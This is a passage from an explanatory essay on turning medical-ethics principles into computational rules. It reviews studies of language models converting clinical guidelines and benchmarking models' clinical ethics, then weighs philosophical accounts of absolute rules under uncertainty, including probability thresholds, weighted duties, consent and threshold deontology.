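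Dyoub and colleagues object that the framework judges each action by one principle at a time and gives no final decision when principles disagree. A doctor who consulted the table would still have to choose a principle. This limits the framework's use as an adviser, but helps users find out which assumption a verdict depends on. The code also assumes that events are deterministic, as Berreby and colleagues explain in *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d'évaluation d'actions selon différents principes éthiques*, a longer French version of the work. The program therefore treats the 20 deaths from Alpha as certain for the group, not as a 20% risk for each patient.

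### Converting clinical guidelines

Writing such rules by hand takes a long time, which has kept most clinical guidelines out of executable form for decades. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model Using Large Language Models*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to convert guidance on diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer. The guidance came from NICE, the body that publishes clinical guidelines for England and Wales.

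The model worked in three steps, with six worked examples to guide it in each:

1. It listed the medical terms in the text, such as symptoms, scans and procedures.
2. It defined the relations between them, such as "the patient has this symptom" or "offer this scan".
3. It combined the terms and relations into rules.

One recommendation is to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 or over who have lost weight and have at least one of seven other symptoms, such as back pain or nausea. The model wrote a rule that requires an age of 60 or over, weight loss and between one and seven of the listed symptoms. People can inspect and correct the output of each step before the next begins.

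The method produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original text, aided by a plain-English version of the rule. They judged most of the pancreatic rules correct. Accuracy was only 54.8% on the lung cancer guideline, which was harder partly because all the worked examples came from the pancreatic one. Gupta and colleagues write that their method did better on both guidelines than asking for the rules in a single step, but the single-step version scored higher on lung cancer, at 58.2%, though the difference was not statistically significant.

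Every rule was valid code that the solver could run, so all the mistakes the clinicians found were errors of translation. The most common error was leaving out a detail, such as the word "urgent" or the disease for which a patient needed surveillance. The model also had trouble with sequences. It turned "offer a scan before draining the bile duct" into a rule without a separate action for the drainage. It invented content only once in the pancreatic rules, when it replaced an ordinary CT scan with a specialised one that the nearby text mentioned often.

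Some recommendations produced no rule. For example, one said that every regional cancer alliance should have rapid access to a certain scanner, which does not concern an individual patient. The three-step method left fewer recommendations without a rule than the single-step method did. Gupta and colleagues regard that as an advantage because a partly wrong rule is easier to fix than a missing one. This is true if somebody notices the error, but in an ethical code, a refusal rule missing the word "competent" would look complete, so the error could be harder to spot than a missing rule.

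The researchers then tested the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists. The language model turned each description into facts, and the solver applied the rules. On average, 89% of the program's recommendations were correct, and it made 77% of those it should have made. The combined score, known as F1, was 82.5%. Most errors came from missing or superfluous facts about the patient, not from the rules. The 20 descriptions triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the test did not cover the rest.

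These figures probably overstate how well the method would work for ethics. It is usually clear whether a patient has jaundice, and NICE writes many of its recommendations as "if" and "then". But a refusal rule depends on terms such as "competent" and "pressured", which two careful readers may interpret differently. Hospital records are also incomplete, and Gupta and colleagues warn that a solver will treat an unrecorded condition as absent. They want clinicians to check the facts as well as the rules.

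### From broad principles to specific rules

An ethical principle such as beneficence is much vaguer than a guideline, so translating its wording into logic is not enough for a program to apply it. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) describes a prototype in which a person and a language model work out specific rules together. The user describes a planning problem and names the principles that matter. The model proposes rules for that situation in English and explains each one. The user can add, delete or edit rules and rate the importance of the ethical features they contain, such as dishonesty, from 1 to 5. The model then writes the rules as code, which the user checks before a planning program produces a plan. The prototype displays this plan beside one made without the ethical rules.

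The examples concern self-driving cars, elderly care and rescue work. In one, a passenger's need for urgent medical attention may justify an unauthorised shortcut that a leisure trip would not. None of the examples is a clinical dilemma, but a hospital could use the same procedure to turn "respect autonomy" into a rule for a particular ward.

Zhong and colleagues report that, in an earlier evaluation of the method, the proposed rules scored 0.82 on an automatic measure of how similar two sentences are in meaning, and the model succeeded in generating code 82.2% of the time. Neither figure measures whether the rules were ethically right, and the similarity measure can give a high score to two sentences that differ only in the word "not".

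The human review is stronger for the English rules than for the code. Reading the code requires knowledge of planning languages, and Zhong and colleagues accept that most experts in medicine or care will lack it. A nurse could approve a sensible English rule without being able to tell that the code encodes a different one. The plain-English versions that Gupta and colleagues gave their clinicians would help, because those versions came from the finished code.

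The encoding also turns a duty into a consideration that can be outweighed, because the system converts ethical features into numerical costs and adds them to the actions in a plan. As with the bonus for autonomy in Pontier and Hoorn's program, the cost may be too low. The rule "never treat a competent adult who refuses" could receive the top rating of 5 and still be outweighed by several minor considerations together.

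The choice of logic matters too. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) compared four logics on 103 examples, 47 of which use forms of reasoning typical of bioethics. Each example has premises, a conclusion and an explanation of how one leads to the other. A language model, either GPT-4o or an early DeepSeek model, translated all three parts into logic, and a theorem prover tried to derive the conclusion. If the proof failed, the model received the failed step and revised the explanation, up to three times.

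First-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", has no symbol for obligation, so the model had to add rules about what obligation implies. The deontic logic KD has such rules built in, including the rule that whatever is obligatory is permitted. The other two logics handle conditional duties, such as what Jones ought to do once he has failed to operate. GPT-4o with KD did best, reaching a proof in 77.67% of the examples. First-order logic did worst overall, though it was best for common-sense reasoning and produced fewer syntax errors.

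In one example, a patient with a high fever is severely confused and refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The explanation for why you ought to treat him already states that he lacks competence and that his refusal is therefore not autonomous, but no logic could derive the conclusion without another sentence. With first-order logic, the model added an exception to the rule about refusals. With one of the conditional logics, it added that promoting wellbeing through life-saving treatment takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous.

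That last sentence is a new moral principle, which the model added to complete the proof. It would also apply to a patient who had signed a valid advance directive against the treatment. The proof still passes because the conclusion follows from the premises. The 77.67% is therefore the rate at which the model found premises that lead to a given conclusion, and some of those premises may be false. Farjami and colleagues do check that the premises are consistent, but a bad principle can be consistent with the other premises.

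### Language models' own clinical ethics

If language models choose the premises, their moral leanings could affect the encoding. None of these studies measured this effect directly, but several tested how models judge clinical cases.

*PrinciplismQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,648 questions based on the four principles, of which 2,182 are multiple-choice questions drawn from textbooks and 1,466 are open questions about cases from the American Medical Association's ethics journal. Medical experts reviewed both sets. In one case, doctors may either discharge a patient or restrain him, and both options are clinically defensible. A language model grades each open answer against a list of points that a good answer should raise, and gives half marks for points that are only partly covered.

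OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, 77.5, with 74.4% of the multiple-choice questions right and a score of 80.7 on the cases. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. Hong and colleagues report removing questions that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly, which is hard to reconcile with o3's 74.4%.

Hong and colleagues conclude that models know ethics better than they apply it. Most models did score lower on the cases than on the multiple-choice questions, but the scores are hard to compare because one is a percentage of correct choices and the other a percentage of points on a marking list. The three models with the highest case scores also did better on the cases than on the multiple-choice questions. Hong and colleagues also say that models struggle with beneficence, especially in the cases, but in their figures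 the weakness appears in the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 51% on beneficence in the multiple-choice questions and 72% in the cases, where its scores on the other principles were about the same.

The automatic grader's marks matched the average of three clinicians' marks slightly better than the clinicians' marks matched each other (0.71 against 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that the grader is usable, but not that it is better than a clinician, because an average is easier to match than one person's marks.

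A high score shows that a model raised the right considerations, but not which one it would follow. Chandak and colleagues tested this with newer models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered all 50 two-option dilemmas ten times, and 25 physicians answered them once. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the dilemmas, and they were no less consistent where physicians were divided.

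To find each model's priorities, Chandak and colleagues scored each option +1, 0 or −1 on each principle, then calculated which weights in a weighted sum of these scores best explained the model's choices. Most models fell within the range of the individual physicians. GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro fell outside it, giving autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The exact weights depend on the disputed labels, but three of these four models remained the furthest from the physicians after the labels changed.

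Zhao and colleagues found a different leaning in dilemmas about rare diseases. All 11 models they tested favoured justice over the other principles in 208 cases, and they usually interpreted justice as equal shares rather than priority for the greatest need. A model with this tendency might encode "allocate fairly" as equal division without mentioning the other interpretation. The models leaned towards justice when a committee was deciding, beneficence when doctors were, and autonomy when patients were. A committee decides in about 60% of the cases, which may explain part of the overall preference for justice.

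A hospital could avoid translation into logic by giving a model its ethical policy in plain English. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten open models, some now old. Each model answered 400 clinical dilemmas with no policy, with the American Medical Association's principles, with World Health Organization guidance on AI in health, and with a short instruction to do no harm. The other nine then graded that model's answers from 0 to 2 on each of the four principles of medical ethics.

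Eight of the ten models got their best overall score with the WHO guidance, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 1.57 to 1.25. The instruction to do no harm lowered the overall scores of five models. A written policy therefore doesn't strictly constrain a language model, and its effect has to be measured for each model.

Yang and colleagues propose a selection procedure with a hard constraint. It rejects any policy that lowers a model's score on any principle by more than 0.1, then picks the remaining policy with the highest score on the principle the hospital cares about most. For Llama-3-8B, it excludes both the WHO guidance and the instruction to do no harm, and selects the American Medical Association's principles. The constraint applies to average scores over many dilemmas, so a policy could pass and still lead the model to override a competent patient's refusal.

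## Applying absolute rules when outcomes are uncertain

A limit on average scores allows a rule to be broken occasionally, but an absolute rule should never be broken. An absolute rule about refusals is workable because a doctor usually knows whether her patient has refused. An absolute rule against causing death is harder to apply because nobody knows in advance which patient a drug will kill.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the difficulty with a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. As in the earlier example of the two infections, a doctor can prescribe a moderately effective drug or gamble on one of two others. Here the patient has only a minor skin complaint, and one of those two drugs would cure him while the other would kill him. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, the moderately effective drug has an expected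 utility of 90 and the others have 0 each, so she should clearly prescribe it. A rule against causing death can guide her only if it also takes account of probabilities.

### From an absolute rule to a ban on treatment

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) and *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) argue that absolute rules cannot be applied acceptably when outcomes are uncertain. They discuss self-defence, war and criminal punishment, but the argument also applies to medicine, for example to a hypothetical tablet that gives lasting relief from arthritis but kills 1 in 10,000 of the people who take it.

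1. Avoiding a wrongful death has lexical priority over relieving pain, so no amount of relief can justify causing one.
2. Avoiding a chance of wrongful death has the same priority, however small the chance.
3. Prescribing the tablet has some chance of causing a wrongful death, and withholding it has none.
4. The doctor must therefore withhold the tablet, however many patients it would help.

If an absolute rule against causing deaths forbids any risk of causing one, it rules out nearly all treatment that only makes people more comfortable, because every drug and operation has some chance of killing someone. Many such rules don't give the same priority to preventing deaths, so they would also forbid surgery with a 1% chance of killing a patient who will certainly die without it.

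Withholding treatment may also risk breaking an absolute rule. Huemer points out that almost any action has a tiny chance of breaking a forgotten promise, so if an absolute duty to keep promises forbade even that risk, almost no action would be permissible.

Giving death an infinitely negative utility fails as a way to encode the rule, as Martin Smith (2025) shows in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. A doctor has three drugs that all cure a fatal disease, but their chances of killing the patient are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so the three drugs get the same score and the program cannot pick the safest.

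Giving each outcome two numbers works better. A death scores (−1, 0) and a headache scores (0, −1). The first number has lexical priority, so the second only breaks ties. The drugs score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the program chooses the third. But the program would also forbid driving to a pharmacy for a friend's headache tablets, because the drive might kill someone.

To avoid such results, a defender of absolute rules has to deny that every chance of a wrongful death has the same priority as the death itself. If the rule applied only when death was certain, it would almost never apply, since people sometimes survive even a massive overdose. According to Huemer, the remaining possibility is that the rule applies once the probability of death passes a threshold between zero and certainty.

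### Probability thresholds

Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000. Above it, no benefit can justify a treatment, and below it a large enough benefit can. The arthritis tablet carries a tenth of that risk, so a doctor may prescribe it to anyone it would help enough. If 10,000 patients take it and their reactions are independent, the probability of at least one death is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

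or about 63%. The combined risk passes 1 in 1,000 with the eleventh patient. The rule therefore permits each prescription but seems to forbid the whole set.

This conflicts with Huemer's principle that "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases like a bomb that is defused if you cut either of two wires but explodes if you cut both. One patient's tablet does not change how another's works, so it is hard to see what could make the combination wrong.

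Jackson and Smith's main example makes it hard to defend judging each action alone. Two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The rule permits shooting a skier who is doing this deliberately, but never one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose shooting is forbidden when the chance of innocence is above 10%, and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. Shooting each skier separately is permitted, but the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%. If one bullet could hit both, the rule would forbid that shot while permitting two separate ones. Similarly, a doctor could prescribe the tablet 10,000 times, but a health minister could not approve the same prescriptions in a single decision.

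Robots with probability limits have this problem too. The transplant drone described earlier had to avoid a playground with a probability of at least 0.75. If it only just meets that standard on each flight, it has about a 6% chance of avoiding the playground on ten flights in a row.

Some defenders apply the threshold to a whole series of actions, which would mean stopping after ten patients. Huemer objects that this would abolish criminal courts. Even if courts convicted people only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, the combined chance of convicting an innocent person over millions of trials would almost certainly exceed the threshold. It is also unclear whose actions belong to the series. If other doctors' prescriptions count, a doctor may have to turn a patient away because of what doctors at another hospital prescribed yesterday. If only her own count, she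 may have to refuse someone a newly qualified colleague would be allowed to treat.

The philosophers Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch instead apply the threshold to each person separately. Each patient has a claim against the doctor, but the 10,000 patients have no additional claim as a group. Nobody's risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, so the doctor may prescribe the tablet to all of them. This suits medicine, where a doctor's main duty is to the patient she is treating.

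The threshold rule works less well when one patient takes the same risk repeatedly. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and each monthly dose carries an independent 1 in 10,000 risk. The patient would have to stop before the eleventh dose, even if it would help as much as the first. The rule can also permit a much worse option than one it forbids. The same threshold would forbid a procedure with a 0.11% chance of killing one patient, but it could permit a hospital to give out 2,000 doses knowing that one was lethal, because each recipient's risk would be only 0.05%. Huemer makes the same point with a soldier who may not shoot one person with a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, but may destroy one of ten cities chosen at random, because each city's risk is only 10%.

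Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, explains that this goes wrong because somebody will get the lethal dose, and that person can complain that the hospital knew somebody would, even though it did not know who.

### Ignoring very small risks

Martin Smith considers a program that keeps two numbers for each outcome but deletes every outcome whose probability is below a cut-off, an idea he takes from the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach. The program rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then compares the options. It can now permit the drive to the pharmacy.

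But the answer depends on how the designer divides up the outcomes. Suppose a pile of 10 million painkillers contains 10 poisoned ones, and the program ignores any outcome less likely than 1 in 5 million. If "poisoned" is a single outcome, its probability is 1 in a million, and the program won't dispense a pill. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so the program ignores them all. If each harmless pill is a separate outcome too, the program ignores every outcome and has none left to use in its calculation.

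A medical program could easily make this mistake. A drug with 20 different fatal side effects, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000, has a total risk of death of about 1 in 500. A program that ignores risks below 1 in 1,000 would count this risk if it stored "fatal reaction" as one outcome, but ignore it if it listed the side effects separately.

Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver would need one, such as failed brakes, but picking a poisoned pill from a pile that contains some would not. "X or Y" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so a designer cannot justify ignoring a risk by dividing it into smaller ones.

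The result is so strict that giving someone a pill for a headache would be wrong if even one pill in a billion were poisoned. The same seems to apply to a drug that killed one user in a billion, apparently at random, though many doctors would accept that risk.

### Rules about intention and consent

A rule can also stay absolute if it covers only what the doctor intends. A doctor who prescribes the arthritis tablet foresees a small chance that the patient will die but does not intend it, so an absolute ban on intentional killing does not forbid the prescription.

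Jackson and Smith object that people cannot be certain of their own intentions. Huemer thinks an absolutist could answer this by counting only conscious intentions, but he raises a harder problem. In his example, a pilot bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot says he did not intend to harm innocent people, because his plan would have worked as well if everyone there had been a soldier. Defenders of double effect have to reject this excuse, presumably because the pilot had good reason to believe the victims were innocent. They then have to decide how probable a victim's innocence must be for the ban on intentionally harming innocent people to apply.

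Similarly, a transplant surgeon who intends to remove a donor's heart may do so only if the donor is dead. If there is a one in a million chance that the diagnosis of death was wrong, her intention does not determine whether she may operate.

Consent deals with many of the other cases. If a patient understands that the arthritis tablet might kill him and decides to take it, his death may be a misfortune without being wrongful. This also explains why a surgeon may perform an operation with a 1% chance of killing the patient.

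Infants and unconscious patients cannot consent, so their treatment needs another justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's principle that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Childhood vaccination may meet this condition, since each child bears a small risk and benefits when others are vaccinated.

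Under a consent rule, the doctor may also be uncertain whether the consent or refusal is valid. In the antibiotic case, she may be 95% sure that the religious patient is refusing freely rather than under pressure from his congregation. If any doubt were enough to set a refusal aside, hardly any refusal would count, but if she had to be certain of pressure first, she would have to accept many coerced refusals. If a hospital accepted 100 refusals, each with an independent 5% chance of resulting from pressure, it would almost certainly accept at least one coerced refusal.

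### Duties weighted by probability

Huemer would give up lexical priority. If the certain breach of a duty has a finite weight W against an action, then a probability p of breaching it has a weight of p × W. Suppose that a wrongful death counts as much as arthritis relief for 5,000 patients. For one patient, a 1 in 10,000 risk of wrongful death then has a weight of 0.5 and the relief has a weight of 1, so the doctor may prescribe the tablet. For 10,000 patients, the weights are 5,000 and 10,000, so the doctor may still prescribe it. The aggregation puzzle does not arise, because both weights grow in proportion to the number of patients.

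The disadvantage is that the rule is no longer absolute. With these numbers, a doctor could deliberately kill one patient if that relieved the arthritis of 5,001 others. A designer could prevent this by making W enormous, but Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing*, objects that a huge penalty distorts decisions under uncertainty. If breaking a rule is worse than losing a million lives, a 1% chance of breaking it is worse than losing 10,000. Someone would then have to let 10,000 people die rather than take a 1% chance of breaking the rule by saving them.

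Absolutists want benefits to justify small risks of breaking a rule but not large ones. Barrington (2022) explains in *Deontological decision theory* that this is hard to put into numbers, because if a benefit outweighs a small risk, a larger benefit should apparently outweigh a larger risk.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, solve this within ordinary expected utility theory by capping the total value of benefits, with each additional benefit adding less than the one before. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, saving lives is worth at most 100, however many people survive, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. No benefit can then justify a certain killing, but a large enough benefit can justify a risk of killing of up to 10%.

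The ceiling can lead to strange decisions about the arthritis tablet. Suppose that relieving n patients is worth 100n/(n + 99), so that the first patient adds 1 and the total never reaches 100. Each prescription has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a death worth −1,000, an expected loss of 0.1. Each further patient adds less than the one before, and the 217th adds slightly less than 0.1. The program would therefore not prescribe the tablet to that patient, although it would help him as much as anyone else. Martin Smith objects to such ceilings because they make one person's well-being worth more than another's.

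Treating all 10,000 patients would have a value of about 99 and an expected loss of 1,000, so the program would treat nobody. Yet for each patient considered alone, the tablet's benefit exceeds the expected loss from the risk, so if the program assessed patients separately, starting from zero each time, it would treat them all.

### Different acts instead of different probabilities

Tenenbaum thinks it is a mistake to multiply duties by probabilities. Multiplication makes sense for someone who wants to produce as much of something as possible, but a rule against killing does not set such a goal. Even if killing a person is disrespectful, a 1% risk of killing him is not necessarily 1% as disrespectful.

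Tenenbaum holds that moral rules apply to intentional acts, and that killing, endangering and imposing a trivial risk are different acts with different rules. The rules forbid killing, allow endangering a life only for a very significant good, and allow imposing trivial risks for small goods. These categories do not simply correspond to ranges of probability. Tenenbaum describes being such a bad shot that firing at a man a few times from ten metres away might be less likely to kill him than driving him as a passenger, yet only the shooting counts as endangering him.

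What people know also affects which acts are open to them. A host who does not know whether a guest is vegetarian should find out rather than calculate which meal is more likely to be suitable. A doctor who is unsure about an allergy should check the patient's record before prescribing. Higher stakes may require better evidence. Someone might know that his llama does not spit, and so let children pet it. Tenenbaum suggests that if he then learned that llama saliva would leave one child in agony for life, he might no longer know that the llama does not spit. Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge depends on the stakes, but a program could require stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

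Tenenbaum accepts that a series of permissible acts can be impermissible as a whole. In one example, a man sometimes takes his dog to work, where an unknown colleague is seriously allergic to dogs. The colleague would be in danger only if trapped with the dog in a broken lift, so the risk is minimal. If the man becomes the lift operator, it is impermissible for him to bring the dog every day, although each ride is as safe as before. Bringing the dog daily is a policy, which is a different act from a single ride.

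Running a national treatment programme is likewise a different act from writing a prescription, so separate rules can apply to it. This makes the aggregation puzzle less paradoxical, but does not settle whether a programme that will probably kill someone is acceptable. Tenenbaum also thinks the boundaries between kinds of act are vague, and that a tiny difference in risk should not make a forbidden act permissible. A formal reasoning system has to draw an exact line unless it can report borderline cases as undecided.

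### When enough benefit overrides a rule

A probability threshold determines whether a rule applies at all, whereas in threshold deontology, as in MoralDM, the rule applies but a large enough benefit overrides it.

*Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) discusses the legal philosopher Michael Moore's version of threshold deontology. Moore holds that one may not torture or kill an innocent person to save two or three others, but that doing so becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, when enough lives are at stake. He gives more weight to preventing horrible consequences than to making people better off. A hospital applying this view might respect a patient's refusal of an antibiotic when only his own life was in danger, but override it if his infection would otherwise kill thousands.

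Alexander objects that such thresholds are arbitrary. With a threshold of 1,000 lives, nothing about killing or rights explains why the thousandth person should make the difference. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, describes the worry that thresholds are "alien additions" that rescue a theory from counterexamples, and replies that it depends on the more basic question of how to understand deontology. A threshold contradicts a rule that is absolute by nature. But if a rule is a weighty reason, as Ross thought, other reasons can outweigh it, and the threshold is the point at which they do.

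This explains why there should be a threshold, but not where it should be. In a thesis defending moderate deontology, Cook proposes setting thresholds by a democratic appeal to people's moral intuitions. That would produce a number, but the experiments on protected values suggest that the number could change with how the question was asked. One could also accept that the exact number is partly arbitrary. The law sets adulthood at 18 even though nobody matures overnight, and few people conclude from this that children and adults should have the same rights.

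A threshold chosen for cases where the outcome is certain can have unexpected effects when it is uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests modelling a rule that gives way only to save 1,000 lives by treating a killing as 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die. An act with a 1% risk of killing someone must then save ten lives to be permitted. A surgeon whose operation has a 1% chance of killing the patient can save only one, so a program using this model would forbid the operation unless it also recorded that the patient's consent made the rule inapplicable.

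### What a program would need

| Position | What the program stores | What it calculates |
|---|---|---|
| No risk is acceptable | The forbidden outcomes | The option least likely to cause one |
| Limit for each patient | The limit and each patient's earlier risks | Each patient's combined risk |
| Limit for a series | The limit and all earlier risks in the series | The combined risk of the whole series |
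| Ignoring small risks | Two utilities for each outcome, a cut-off and a way of grouping outcomes | Expected utilities without the ignored outcomes |
| Ignoring abnormal outcomes | The same, with a rank for how abnormal each outcome is | The same, with a cut-off for abnormality |
| Intention or consent | The doctor's aim, the patient's decision and the evidence for each | Whether the rule applies |
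| Weighted duties | A finite weight for each duty | Probability × weight, compared with the expected benefit |
| Ceiling on benefits | The ceiling, the penalties and the benefits already provided | Expected utility |
| Separate rules for kinds of act | Definitions of each act and what the doctor knows | Which definition fits |
| Threshold deontology | The benefit that overrides each rule | Whether the benefit is large enough |

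The medical advisers described earlier assess one case at a time. To apply a limit to combined risks, they would need new records and information about how the risks are related. The 63% figure assumes that the 10,000 patients' reactions are independent. If the only danger were a 1 in 10,000 chance that the whole batch is contaminated and will kill everyone who takes it, the expected number of deaths would still be one, but the probability of at least one death would fall from 63% to 0.01%. A program with a limit of 1 in 1,000 on that probability would reject the independent risks and accept the batch that could kill all 10,000 patients.
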